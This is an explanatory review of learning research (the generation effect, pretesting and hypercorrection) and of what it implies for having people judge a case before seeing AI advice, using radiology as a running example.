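# What productive failure and the generation effect suggest about judging before seeing AI advice

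## What it means to attempt first, with a teacher and with an AI adviser

The generation effect and productive failure, both from research on learning, concern what people gain by trying to produce an answer before receiving it. The generation effect is the finding that people remember material better when they produce it themselves than when they read it. Productive failure is a teaching design in which students first try, and usually fail, to solve a problem on a concept they haven't been taught. The teacher then explains the concept using their attempts. Some AI decision aids require a step that looks similar. In a judge-first procedure, the user records a judgment, sees the AI's advice, and may then revise the judgment. The alternative is concurrent advice, where the case and the AI's advice appear together.

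A teacher might give a student a list of the points one player scored in each game of a season and ask how consistent the player is. The student hasn't yet had a lesson on standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average. She will probably come up with something clumsy, and then the lesson follows. Similarly, a radiologist might read a scan and enter her own findings before software shows her any areas it has flagged as suspicious. Both do some work that the teacher or the software could have spared them.

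If attempting a problem first helps a student, judging a scan before seeing the AI's advice might also help a radiologist. This inference needs testing, and it combines three claims that could each be true or false independently of the others. Judging first might improve the radiologist's current decisions, so that she misses fewer tumors and raises fewer false alarms. It might help her rely on the AI more appropriately, following its flags when they are right and overruling them when they are wrong. And it might make her better at reading scans next year, including when the software is down.

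Classroom research directly tests only the claim about later skill. Researchers test students after the lesson and don't count their first attempts against them, whereas a radiologist's reading goes into a patient's record. For decisions and reliance, the education findings offer only an analogy, and the evidence has to come from experiments in which people receive advice.

### Performance and learning

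In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) define learning as lasting changes in what someone knows or can do. These changes survive a delay and support transfer, which is applying what one has learned to a new kind of problem. They define performance as the temporary ups and downs that an observer can see during practice or right after it. An observer therefore has to infer learning, usually from a later test.

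Performance during practice can understate or overstate learning. Soderstrom and Bjork give the example of a newcomer to a city who rides the bus to work every day. She learns the route, but her behavior doesn't show it until she has to drive. Bjork and Bjork (2011), in *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way*, describe a 1979 experiment by Shea and Morgan in which performance overstated learning. Participants practiced three movement patterns, each of which required knocking down three of six small barriers in a set order as fast as possible. One group practiced the patterns in blocks and the other in a random mix, with 18 trials per pattern for everyone. The blocked group improved faster. But on a randomly mixed test ten days later, the blocked group seemed to have learned almost nothing, and the mixed group did far better. If Shea and Morgan had measured only performance during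 training, they would have recommended blocked practice.

The distinction between performance and learning is slightly different for someone working with an AI, because experiments often measure accuracy while the AI's help is still available. Performance is how well she does now with whatever help is present, and learning is what she can do later without it. A hospital could see accuracy jump on the day the AI's flags arrive and still not know whether its radiologists had become better at reading scans.

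Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulties" in 1994 for conditions that slow learners down during practice but improve what they retain. Examples include spacing out study sessions, mixing topics, varying the conditions of practice, and testing oneself instead of rereading. Bjork and Bjork explain these effects with two quantities. Retrieval strength is how easily something comes to mind now, and it alone determines performance. Storage strength is how firmly something is connected to everything else the person knows, and it slows forgetting. On their theory, the more accessible something already is, the less studying it again adds to its storage strength. So a learner who has partly forgotten a formula gains more from recalling it than one who has just read it.

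Their list of helpful difficulties also includes producing an answer when one could have looked it up, but they say a difficulty helps only if the learner has the background knowledge or skill to respond to it. In *Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice*, Bjork and Bjork (2020) state this condition a little more loosely. The learner should be able to succeed, or at least to recall relevant parts of the skill, which may make the study that follows more effective. After years of training, the radiologist meets the strict condition on most scans, while the student who has never heard of standard deviation can meet only the looser one. So even if both gain from going first, they may gain in different ways.

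### Effect sizes

Studies of learning use different tests, so a four-point gain on one is not comparable with a four-point gain on another. Researchers therefore report an effect size, usually written as d or g, which is the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations.

Suppose two classes sit the same test. One averages 74 and the other 70, and the scores within each class have a standard deviation of 10. Dividing the 4-point difference by 10 gives d = 0.4. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the stronger class did better than about 66 percent of the weaker class. With a standard deviation of 20, the classes would overlap more and d would be only 0.2. The statistic g is d with a small downward correction for small samples. With ten students in each class, a d of 0.4 corresponds to a g of about 0.38.

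An effect size does not indicate when students were tested or what help they had. It would be a mistake to average a d of 0.4 from a test at the end of the lesson, which is an effect on performance, with a d of 0.4 from a test taken a month later without notes, which is an effect on learning.

### The judge-adviser experiment

Since the 1990s, psychologists who study advice have mostly used one procedure, the judge-adviser experiment. A participant, the judge, makes an estimate and then receives one from an adviser, who may be a person or a machine. She then gives a second estimate, either keeping her first or changing it.

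Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, ran a version with AI advisers. In one of their tasks, participants read 50 short profiles of Americans from the 1990s, with details such as age, education, occupation and weekly working hours. For each profile, they predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year and rated their confidence. Then they saw an AI's prediction with a brief explanation, and gave a final prediction and a new confidence rating. The researchers chose AI models that were right exactly 70 percent of the time, so a participant who always followed the advice would have got 15 answers wrong.

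When the answer is a number, the standard measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 40 coins, sees an AI's answer of 60, and settles on 50. She moved 10 coins toward advice that was 20 coins away, so the weight of advice is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 40 and 1 if she had adopted the AI's answer. The weight can also fall outside that range. It would be 1.25 if she had overshot to 65 and −0.25 if she had backed away to 35. If the advice equals her first guess, the weight is undefined because it requires dividing by zero.

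A high weight of advice does not prove good judgment. If the jar holds 52 coins, settling on 50 worked well. Her own guess was off by 12 and the AI's by 8, but they erred in opposite directions, so the compromise was off by only 2. If the jar holds 62, she should have taken the AI's number. Going halfway is a sensible default when the adviser is about as good as the judge and makes different mistakes. The judge should give more weight to a much better adviser and less to a much worse one.

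Averages of this measure can also hide how individuals responded. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues pooled more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-adviser studies and separated people who declined the advice, adopted it outright or compromised. Compromise was the most common response overall, but the mix varied a great deal, and in some studies declining was more common. An average of 0.5 could therefore mean that everyone moved halfway towards the advice, or that half the people ignored it and the other half copied it.

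### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance means following wrong advice. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI's mistaken diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms. Underreliance means rejecting correct advice. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) describes a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, with possibly fatal results.

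Overreliance describes what people do, whatever they feel about the machine. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish it from trust because people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A radiologist might distrust the software and still accept its flags without checking them at the end of a long shift. Ibrahim and colleagues also distinguish overreliance, which is a failure on a particular occasion, from dependence, which is a habit of letting the AI replace one's own judgment and can erode skill. Either can occur without the other, so the claim about reliance and the claim about later skill need separate evidence.

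When a decision has only two options, people can't move partway toward the advice, so researchers look at whether they switch their answer. The outcomes in the table come from *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which calls underreliance "incorrect self-reliance".

| First judgment | AI advice | Final judgment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own answer | Correct self-reliance |
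| Right | Wrong | Switches to the AI's | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the AI's | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps own answer | Underreliance |

In all four rows, the first judgment and the advice disagree. When they match, the final answer doesn't show whether the person relied on the advice, because they may just be keeping their own answer. This complicates any comparison of the two procedures. A radiologist who sees the flags from the start records no first judgment, so nobody can tell whether a wrong flag changed her mind or only confirmed a mistake she would have made anyway. Both cases are overreliance under the broader definition, but only the first is under the table's definition, which *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) shares.

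Most research on the subject builds the first judgment into its method. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured one or both kinds of error. They found that 20 had people judge before seeing the advice and 4 showed the advice at once (some did both). Because researchers commonly use the first judgment for measurement, everyone in the experiment makes one. To learn what the first judgment itself does, an experimenter needs a second group that sees the advice at once, and a measure that works for both groups, such as how often people end up wrong when the AI is wrong.

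It matters to count both errors, following wrong advice and rejecting right advice. In an invented example, an AI is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. With concurrent advice, a reader follows the AI on 76 of its 80 right calls and 14 of its 20 wrong ones, so she gets 76 + 6 = 82 cases right. If judging first made her more independent, she might follow 66 of the right calls and only 6 of the wrong ones. Her overreliance would fall by more than half, but she would get 66 + 14 = 80 cases right. A study that reported only the fall from 14 to 6 would make judging first look like a clear success.

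### Why designers ask for a first judgment

The usual reason for having people judge before they see AI advice is to reduce overreliance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, note that people with AI decision aids frequently accept wrong suggestions, including when they would have chosen better alone. Adding an explanation to each suggestion does not appear to fix this. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people rarely weigh suggestions one by one, and instead form a general impression of the system's competence and follow a rule of thumb. Their remedy is cognitive forcing, an interface feature that makes users think before they can accept advice, for example by requiring them to answer first or to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion. The case for answering first rests partly on anchoring, the pull that a number or suggestion exerts on later judgments. Buçinca and colleagues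 also expected that people who had committed to an answer would be curious about why the AI disagreed.

People usually give too little weight to advice from other people. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, a 2026 paper, notes that they typically move only about a third of the way toward a human adviser's view, and contrasts this with its own five experiments, in which mere access to AI advice that was usually wrong almost stopped participants from answering "I don't know". The comparison is loose because the one-third figure comes from judge-adviser studies, in which people give their own estimate before seeing any advice, and that commitment may be part of what makes them stubborn. If it is, a judge-first procedure could make people somewhat stubborn toward AI advice too.

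## Why people remember answers they produced better than answers they read

Before 1978, psychologists had only scattered evidence on whether people remember a word better when they come up with it themselves. If one person makes up her own words and another reads words from an experimenter's list, the first may remember more simply because she picked words that were already easy for her to remember. Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, avoided this problem by having people produce words while giving them almost no choice about which words to produce.

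In the generating condition, students saw a rule, a cue word and the first letter of the answer. Given the rule "synonym", the cue "rapid" and the letter f, nearly everyone comes up with "fast". In the reading condition, the card showed both "rapid" and "fast". Students in both conditions said the two words aloud once, so the conditions differed only in whether students had to supply "fast" themselves.

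### The five experiments

In the first experiment, 24 University of Toronto students each went through 100 cards. Half of the students produced the answers and half read them. The cards covered five rules: association (lamp–light), category (ruby–diamond), opposite (long–short), synonym (sea–ocean) and rhyme (save–cave). On a recognition test, the students then picked the word they had studied from sets of three. Those who had produced the words recognized more of them and were more confident about the ones they got right. The advantage was about the same whether students had four seconds per card or set their own pace, and it did not differ reliably between rules.

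In the second experiment, 12 students did both tasks and again remembered the words they had produced better than the words they had read. Knowing that a test was coming made no difference. Slamecka and Graf also asked them to mark whether they had produced or read each word they recognized. They were right 74 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

The third experiment tested whether producing an answer just makes people more alert to everything on the card. It used 24 students and 66 rhyming pairs. Some students took a recognition test on the answers and others on the cue words. Producing an answer improved recognition of the answers but not of the cues, even though a student can't find a rhyme without attending to the cue.

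The last two experiments tested recall, which is harder than recognition because the word isn't there to recognize. In free recall, people write down whatever they can remember without hints. Over five rounds, twelve students studied 60 pairs and tried to recall the answers. They recalled more of the answers they had produced than of those they had read, although the gap narrowed in the last two rounds. In cued recall, people see one word of a pair and supply the other. Across five rounds, 24 students recalled 68 percent of the answers they had produced and 61 percent of those they had read. For the cue words, the figures were 53 and 51 percent. The difference between the seven-point gap for answers and the two-point gap for cues was not statistically reliable, so Slamecka and Graf left open whether producing an answer also helps people recall the cue.

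These experiments were small and tested students soon after study, and only the first compared separate groups. In scoring the first two, Slamecka and Graf left out words that students had failed to produce correctly. This removed few words, since the median error rates were 6 and 7 percent, but it means those results describe memory for correct answers.

### How large the benefit is

Bertsch, Pesta and colleagues (2007) combined 445 effect sizes from 86 studies in their review *The generation effect* and found an average of 0.40. The effect sizes varied a lot, and much of the later work has tried to explain why.

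The largest review, *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint* (McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues, 2020), covers 310 experiments with 804 comparisons between reading and producing. People remembered about 48 percent of what they had read and 58 percent of what they had produced. This gain of 10 percentage points is an effect size of 0.4 if scores have a standard deviation of 25 points. Smaller studies reported larger gains, which can happen when studies that find nothing stay unpublished. After adjusting for this, McCurdy and colleagues still estimated a gain of 8 points.

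The table gives some of their averages. The rows on design, test and material cover memory for the item itself, while the others also include memory for details such as where it appeared.

| Condition | Remembered after reading | Remembered after producing |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 47.8% | 58.1% |
| Same people read and produce | 45.6% | 60.0% |
| Separate groups read and produce | 50.0% | 57.3% |
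| Recognition test | 62.2% | 76.7% |
| Cued recall test | 52.7% | 65.9% |
| Free recall test | 26.8% | 36.3% |
| Real words | 47.1% | 60.3% |
| Numbers | 39.2% | 60.0% |
| Made-up words | 43.9% | 44.3% |
| Fixed time per item | 47.6% | 56.5% |
| Own pace | 48.1% | 64.0% |
| Immediate test | 47.9% | 57.9% |
| Test more than a day later | 44.4% | 60.8% |

The delay results matter most for learning. After more than a day, the gain from producing answers was about 16 points instead of 10, as one would expect of a desirable difficulty. Only 40 of the comparisons used a delay that long.

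Word lists are very different from what students or radiologists read. *Text Generation Benefits Learning* (Schindler and Richter, 2023) reviewed 20 studies that used whole passages. One group might fill in missing letters or put scrambled sentences back in order, while another read the same passage intact. Across 129 effect sizes, the average benefit of generating text was g = 0.41, very close to the figure for word lists.

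Restoring a damaged passage takes longer than reading a clean one, but the extra time does not seem to fully explain the benefit. Studies that gave both groups the same limited time found an effect of 0.45, and those that set no limit found 0.37, which is not a reliable difference. With words, the gain is larger when people set their own pace (about 16 points, against 9 at a fixed pace), so extra time may add something there. Most studies fixed the pace, though, and still found a benefit.

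The 0.41 average for texts is probably too high. One correction for missing studies lowered it to 0.28, though a second check found no sign of bias. Studies published after 2000 averaged 0.28, against 0.63 for older ones. Nearly all the effects came from tests of what the text explicitly stated. Only six came from tests that required people to go beyond the text, and their average of 0.21 was not reliably different from zero.

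### Explanations for the benefit

Slamecka and Graf rejected the simplest explanation, that producing an answer gives people extra practice with it. Students said each word once in both conditions, and the readers if anything had more time to rehearse it because they could see the answer from the start.

Effort is another possible explanation, but the evidence for it is weak. McCurdy and colleagues looked at studies that compared easy and hard versions of a production task. The memory gain was 17.7 points for the easy versions and 17.1 for the hard ones. They caution that researchers have no common measure of effort and that a harder task may not always require more of it. Still, the similar gains are a reason to doubt that a decision aid helps memory just by making people work harder.

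One explanation is that producing an answer makes people process its meaning. A person can read "fast" aloud without thinking about its meaning, but she can't produce it as a synonym for "rapid" without considering what "rapid" means. If this explains the benefit, producing a meaningless item shouldn't help. McElroy and Slamecka tested this in 1982 by having people produce rhymes that were either real words (sand–band) or made-up ones (sand–dand). Producing the rhymes helped only with the real words. A larger review also found a gain of 13 points for words and almost none for made-up words. Gardiner and Hampton (1985) were among those who found the benefit for meaningful items that aren't words, such as the answers to arithmetic problems. Numbers showed the largest gain, about 21 points.

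Slamecka and Graf doubted this explanation because rhymes, which require attention to sound more than meaning, seemed to work as well as synonyms, but their samples were too small to settle the question. In the pooled data, producing a word related in meaning to the cue improved scores by about 12 points, compared with about 7 for producing a rhyme. Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a student has to think about the meaning or sound of the cue as well as the answer, yet in the third experiment producing the answer improved memory for the answer but not for the cue.

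Hirshman and Bjork (1988) argued that no single mechanism could explain why the benefit of producing a word differed in size between cued and free recall. In their two-factor theory, producing a word strengthens memory for both the word and its connection to the cue. McDaniel, Waddill and Einstein (1988), in *A contextual account of the generation effect*, proposed a third factor, the connections among the answers on a list.

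Recognition depends mostly on memory for the item itself, cued recall on its link to the cue, and free recall on the links among items, since one remembered word has to lead to the next. McCurdy and colleagues found that producing answers improved memory on all three tests, which supports the idea that producing an answer helps memory in more than one way. The gain was smallest in free recall, probably because most production tasks give people no reason to compare one answer with another.

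Producing words draws attention to each one separately, which may disrupt memory for their order. Someone who reads a list straight through learns that order, which helps her recall the words later. When one list mixes produced and read words, the disruption affects the whole list, and the produced words keep their advantage. When one group produces an entire list and another reads it, only the producers lose the order, and this can cancel their advantage.

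Studies of texts support the distinction between items and relations. A story's familiar shape already connects its events, so readers need more help with the details than with the connections. An explanatory text tends to draw attention to individual facts and leave readers to connect them. Filling in missing letters directs attention to details, and it helped more with stories (effect size 0.57) than with explanatory texts (0.23). Unscrambling sentences makes people work out how the parts fit together, and with explanatory texts it helped much more (0.77) than filling in letters did. With stories, the two tasks did not differ reliably. Schindler and Richter conclude that producing material helps most when it prompts thinking that reading the text would not.

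People tend to do better on a test that calls for the same kind of thinking they did while studying. Producing a word involves thinking about its meaning, while reading it involves looking at it. If this match matters, people who produce a word should remember its meaning and origin better than people who read it, and its appearance worse. McCurdy and colleagues found that producing improved memory for details such as where a word came from by 8 points, and reduced memory for details such as its font color by about 5. They describe the result as strong support, but the loss on appearance is less certain. Their test of it was highly significant, yet the 95 percent interval they report runs from a loss of 12.5 points to a gain of 2.

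This explanation is compatible with the other two. Producing an answer changes what people attend to, and the benefit depends on whether the test covers what they attended to.

### Why freer answers are easier to remember

Slamecka and Graf's students had very little freedom in what they produced, which made the comparison clean but may have understated the benefit. McCurdy and colleagues sorted production tasks by how many hints they gave. The most constrained tasks give a rule ("opposite"), a cue and part of the answer (open–cl___), medium tasks give the rule and the cue, and the least constrained give only the cue (open–____). People remembered 53 percent of their answers from the most constrained tasks, 59 percent from the medium ones and 64 percent from the least constrained.

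The advantage of loose tasks appeared almost entirely in free recall, where people remembered 48 percent of their answers from loose tasks and 30 percent from tight ones. In recognition, the scores were 75 and 71 percent, too close to tell apart. This suggests that freedom strengthens an answer's connections more than memory for the answer itself. Someone given only "open" must find her own way to an answer, and she can use it again when she tries to recall that answer. If the card also shows "cl", she hardly needs to think about "open".

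The advantage may again come from choice, because people with more freedom may pick words that are memorable to them. McCurdy and colleagues reply that they also found the advantage in their own experiments that controlled for this. Their review alone can't rule out this explanation, because it compares scores across different studies, and the two people who sorted the tasks agreed only moderately.

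A decision aid can also restrict the user's first judgment to a few answers or leave it open. A radiologist might tick "suspicious" or "not suspicious", or she might describe the finding in her own words. If the results for words carry over, she should recall the description better than the tick, though none of these studies tested anything like a medical report.

### Where the benefit shrinks or disappears

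The design of an experiment can inflate the effect. Hirshman and Bjork warned that when the same people both read and produce words, they may pay more attention to the words they produce and less to the ones they read. In McCurdy and colleagues' data, the gain was 14 points when the same people did both and 7 when separate groups did. Some researchers had argued that the whole effect was an artifact of this kind, but the 7-point gain is evidence against that. It is also a better guide to what would happen if one hospital had its staff judge every scan before seeing AI advice and another did not.

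In free recall, people who read a whole list often remember as much as people who produced one, and sometimes more, according to Karpicke and Zaromb (2010), quoted in Matuschak's *Generation effect*. They attribute this to disrupted memory for the order of the items. The benefit also depends on when people are tested. McCurdy and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Mulligan and Peterson in which separate groups read or produced words. The readers recalled more on an immediate test, but two days later the producers had forgotten less and recalled slightly more.

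The pattern differs for texts, where the benefit was largest in free recall (0.60, against 0.27 for cued recall). Schindler and Richter suggest this is because texts are richer material. The benefit may disappear in long texts, since the average effect was 0.05 for those of more than 900 words. But only 12 effects came from texts that long, and length did not reliably predict the benefit once Schindler and Richter accounted for other differences between studies.

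A more basic limit is that people have to be able to produce the answer. Slamecka and Graf chose prompts that almost any student could complete, such as "rapid–f", whereas a learner often faces terms that mean nothing to her yet. Made-up words are an extreme case, and producing them usually doesn't help memory, though it can if the learner has something to connect them to. In an experiment in *A Generation Advantage for Multiplication Skill and Nonword Vocabulary Acquisition*, people learned made-up terms paired with common English nouns, and those who produced the terms remembered them better. Guessing wrong can also help if a correction follows, but that is a different procedure from completing prompts like Slamecka and Graf's.

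### Memory for an answer and the quality of an answer

Slamecka and Graf's students had nothing to decide, because the experimenters had chosen "fast" as the answer before the session began. They scored only whether a student remembered it later. Most of the research that followed also tested memory for answers chosen in advance. A generation effect of 0.4 means that people remember more of what they produced, but it doesn't show that their answers were better than the ones they would have read.

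A radiologist who writes "nodule, left lung" before the software displays its flags has to decide what the scan shows. If the patient's doctor calls a week later, she should remember the finding better than if she had only read the same words on the screen, because she had to connect them with what she saw and they mean a great deal to her. She would probably also remember that the finding was her own, as Slamecka and Graf's students usually did with words they had produced.

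Suppose the nodule was really a blood vessel seen end-on. The explanations for the generation effect depend on how she arrived at the words and what they mean to her, and a mistaken finding can mean as much to her as a correct one. If those explanations are right, writing the finding down first would make the mistaken nodule easier to remember too. There is less evidence for mistakes, because Slamecka and Graf left wrong answers out of their recognition scores.

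## What happens when the first answer is wrong

A radiologist who records a blood vessel as a nodule may remember her mistake well, and making it may also help her learn more from the correction. People who guess wrong and then see the right answer often remember that answer better than people who spent the same time studying it, which psychologists call the pretesting effect. Some researchers call the procedure errorful generation because most of the answers learners generate are wrong, unlike those in Slamecka and Graf's experiments.

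### Guessing before seeing the answer

Kornell, Hays and Bjork (2009), in *Unsuccessful retrieval attempts enhance subsequent learning*, ran six experiments with questions that people were almost sure to get wrong. The first two used made-up trivia questions such as "What peace treaty ended the Calumet War?", and the other four used weakly related word pairs such as whale–mammal. In the guessing condition, participants saw "whale" for 8 seconds while they tried to guess its partner, then saw the complete pair for 5 seconds. In the reading condition, they saw the complete pair for all 13 seconds.

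Few people who see "whale" think of "mammal" first, and about 97 percent of the guesses were wrong. Kornell and colleagues excluded the correct guesses, so the guessers couldn't do better just because they already knew some answers.

The readers spent more than twice as long with the right answer and had no wrong guess to confuse it with, but the guessers still remembered more. Scientific American's *The Pluses of Getting It Wrong* reports that the guessers' recall was about 10 percent better, both immediately and about 38 hours later.

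### Questions before a text

*The Pretesting Effect* (Richland, Kornell and Kao, 2009) describes an experiment closer to schoolwork. Undergraduates read a two-page text about an artist who lost his color vision after a car accident. One group spent 2 minutes answering five questions before reading, such as what doctors call total color blindness caused by brain damage, and then had 8 minutes to read. The other group read for the full 10 minutes. Everyone then took a ten-question test on the text that included those five questions.

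The table gives scores on the questions that one group had already tried to answer. Richland and colleagues dropped any question that a student had answered correctly before reading.

| Experiment | Highlighting in the text | Time of test | Extra reading time | Questions first | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Immediate | 56% | 75% | 1.1 |
| 2 | Key sentences in italics | Immediate | 54% | 71% | 0.61 |
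| 3 | Keywords in bold | Immediate | 64% | 82% | 0.84 |
| 4 | Half the keywords in bold | One week later | 45% | 55% | 0.45 |
| 5 | Half the key phrases in italics | Immediate | 63% | 90% | 1.1 |

Because students in the first experiment might have learned from the questions what to look for, Richland and colleagues highlighted the important parts of the text for both groups in the later experiments. Students who had tried the questions still did better.

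The fifth experiment added a third group, who memorized the questions without being asked to answer them. These students expected to quiz someone else and had to write the questions out from memory. They scored 78 percent. Of the 27-point gain from trying to answer, about 15 points therefore seem to come from knowing the questions well and 12 from the attempt itself. Some of the memorizers may have guessed at the answers anyway, in which case the attempt accounts for more.

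The benefit was still present after a week. It was 10 points in the fourth experiment, compared with 18 points in the third, where students took the test immediately. Richland and colleagues call these effects comparable. The experiments differed in other ways too, but they show no sign of the larger gain after a delay that McCurdy and colleagues found for the generation effect.

Other researchers have found similar gaps with other texts. *Interpolated pretesting can boost memory of related and distinct prose materials*, a 2024 paper, includes an experiment in which people studied material in four segments. Those who guessed the answers to questions before studying got fewer than 8 percent right in any segment, but they later recalled 63 percent of the answers they had missed. People who only studied recalled 49 percent.

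### How large the benefit is and how far it spreads

*Guessing as a learning intervention* (St. Hilaire, Chan and Ahn, 2023) combined 97 effect sizes from experiments with texts and video lectures, with nearly 8,000 participants. It excluded studies that used word pairs and studies in which the experimenter supplied the answer right after each guess, so learners had to find the answers in the material themselves.

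On the questions that learners had seen beforehand, the average benefit was g = 0.54. Publication bias doesn't seem to explain much of it. Unpublished studies averaged 0.49 and published ones 0.59, and a correction for missing studies lowered the overall figure only to 0.45. The benefit was 0.65 when learners had to guess and 0.22 when they merely saw the questions, which fits the results of Richland and colleagues' fifth experiment.

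The benefit was also larger for factual questions (0.58) than for conceptual ones (0.28), although this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Hausman and Rhodes (2018), in *When Pretesting Fails to Enhance Learning*, used conceptual questions, such as what follows from more carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. To answer this, a reader has to connect carbon dioxide to warming, warming to melting ice, and melting ice to rising seas, rather than just spot a phrase in the text.

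On material that the questions did not cover, the average benefit was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. Some studies found a gain and others a loss, perhaps because readers who look for particular answers skim the rest. Richland and colleagues found no clear difference. In their first experiment, students who had answered questions first scored 50 percent on the new questions, while those with extra reading time scored 56 percent, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

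If this carries over to reading scans, a radiologist who commits to a view about a possible nodule should remember the correct answer about the nodule better, but probably not the rest of the scan.

### When the guess has nothing to do with the answer

In the word-pair experiments, the wrong guesses were usually related to the answer. Someone who sees "whale" and guesses "ocean" is at least thinking about whales when "mammal" appears. Huelser and Metcalfe (2012) suspected that guessing helps only when the paired words are related. They gave some people related pairs and others unrelated pairs, and tested whether people remembered more after guessing for 5 seconds and then seeing the answer for 5 seconds than after only studying the pair. Guessing first led to better memory for related pairs but did not help with unrelated ones.

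Grimaldi and Karpicke (2012), in *When and why do retrieval attempts enhance subsequent encoding?*, also found that guessing helped people remember related pairs like tide–beach but not pairs of unrelated words. Cyr and Anderson (2018) describe their own earlier work showing that healthy older adults, not only students, benefit from making errors related to the meaning of the answer.

Potts and Shanks (2014) tested this limit with words that people had never seen before, either rare English words or foreign vocabulary. People who guessed wrong and then saw the meaning did better on the final test than people who had only read the meaning and people who had picked a wrong meaning from a list. Huelser and Metcalfe's result would not predict this benefit, because someone who doesn't recognize a word can guess a related meaning only by luck. Seabrooke, Mitchell and colleagues (2021), in *The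 benefits of impossible tests*, likewise found that guessing the meaning of Finnish words helped English speakers recognize the translations later.

The two sets of results may be compatible, because the tests were different. Huelser and Metcalfe showed people the first word of a pair and asked them to recall the second, so they had to remember which words went together. The experiments with unfamiliar words asked people to choose the right meaning from several options. They might manage that because one option seems familiar, even if they only weakly remember which foreign word it goes with. Seabrooke and other colleagues reported in 2019 that guessing improved memory for the words themselves but not for the links between them. If this explanation is right, a wild guess makes the answer more memorable without tying it to the question.

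A trained radiologist's errors will mostly be related to the right answer. She mistakes a vessel for a nodule because the two look alike on a scan, so her error is closer to the whale–mammal case than to a guess at Finnish. A novice who doesn't know what she's looking at may be closer to guessing at Finnish.

Whether users produce an answer or pick one could also matter for decision aids. A user who ticks a box marked "suspicious" is picking an answer, as people did from Potts and Shanks's lists. In that study, picking a wrong answer helped less than producing one.

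### Why a wrong guess can help

One explanation is that searching for an answer brings related knowledge to mind, so the right answer has more to connect to. Richland and colleagues give the example of a student who is asked how a colorblind artist tells red traffic lights from green ones. Even if she can't answer, she may picture a traffic light, imagine driving up to it, and think about what could go wrong. When she later reads the answer, she can connect it to those thoughts.

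This would explain why guessing helped Huelser and Metcalfe's participants only with related pairs, since thinking about tides doesn't prepare someone for an unrelated word. Two experiments by Grimaldi and Karpicke also fit this explanation. In one, people studied a wrong pair, such as tide–wave, before they saw tide–beach. This didn't help them as guessing did, so having a wrong word in mind isn't enough to produce the benefit. In the other, a hint (tide–wa__) steered people to one particular wrong word, and guessing no longer helped and may even have hurt. Guessing seems to help only when people are free to search for an answer.

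Another explanation is that guessing makes learners curious. After failing to answer a question, a person knows what she doesn't know, and she may pay more attention when the answer comes. St. Hilaire and colleagues describe a 1973 experiment by Bull and Dizney that supports this. Some participants got a plain question about why the Balinese sent their daughters to train as schoolteachers. Others got a more puzzling version, which asked why high-caste families did so if people generally see teachers as middle class. Only the puzzling questions improved learning. Buçinca and colleagues expected the same curiosity from people using decision aids.

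Curiosity can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't account for why related guesses help recall more than unrelated ones. It may matter more with texts, where the learner has to find the answer among a lot of other material. In a 2020 study by St. Hilaire and Carpenter, people tried some questions about a video lecture, then took notes on it. Trying the questions helped only with answers they then found and wrote down.

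Seabrooke and colleagues set out to test a third explanation: that the gap between the guess and the truth produces an error signal, and that this signal strengthens memory for the right answer. This explanation is hard to separate from curiosity, since both predict that a learner will process the answer more thoroughly after a wrong guess.

If the benefit depends on what is active in the learner's mind when the answer arrives, it should shrink when the answer is delayed. The evidence is mixed. *When and Why a Failed Test Potentiates the Effectiveness of Subsequent Study* (Hays, Kornell and Bjork, 2012) found that failed guesses helped when the right answer came immediately but, with one exception, not when it came later. *The Pretesting Effect* (Mera, Dianova and Marin-Garcia, 2025) delayed the answer by 24 hours in one experiment and 48 hours in another. Immediate answers worked better,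 but even after these delays the guessers remembered more than people who had only read the material. So delay probably weakens the benefit without always removing it. This matters in medicine, where a biopsy may settle a question days after the radiologist has moved on to other patients.

### Confident mistakes

Butterfield and Metcalfe (2001) asked people general-knowledge questions, had them rate their confidence in each answer, and told them the right answer whenever they were wrong. On a retest, people were more likely to have corrected the errors they had been most confident about, which Butterfield and Metcalfe called hypercorrection. This is surprising, since it seems natural to expect confident errors to be harder to correct.

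Surprise is one likely cause. Someone who is certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia will take notice when she learns that it's Canberra, while someone who was guessing has no reason to be surprised. In a 2009 study by Fazio and Marsh, people remembered incidental details of feedback, such as its color, better when the feedback had surprised them.

Prior knowledge is another possible explanation for hypercorrection. People tend to be confident about subjects they know something about, so someone who is sure that Sydney is Australia's capital has probably heard of Canberra and needs only a reminder. Metcalfe and Finn found in 2011 that people were more likely to get the answer right on a second guess, before anyone had told them what it was, if their first error was a confident one. This suggests that hypercorrection has less to do with confident mistakes themselves than with people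 already almost knowing the right answer.

Errors fixed through hypercorrection can also return. Butler, Fazio and Marsh (2011) retested people after a week and found that people were still more likely to have corrected their confident errors than their hesitant ones. But when people had forgotten the right answer, they tended to go back to the errors they had been confident about. A single correction can therefore override a firm belief for a while without erasing it, and a radiologist who was sure that vessels of a certain shape were nodules may need to see the correction more than once.

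### When nobody corrects the error

Some psychologists of the 1950s and 1960s, including B. F. Skinner, thought that giving a wrong answer makes a person more likely to give it again, so learners should avoid errors altogether. The pretesting experiments seem to refute this, but in all of them learners either saw the right answer or had the chance to find it.

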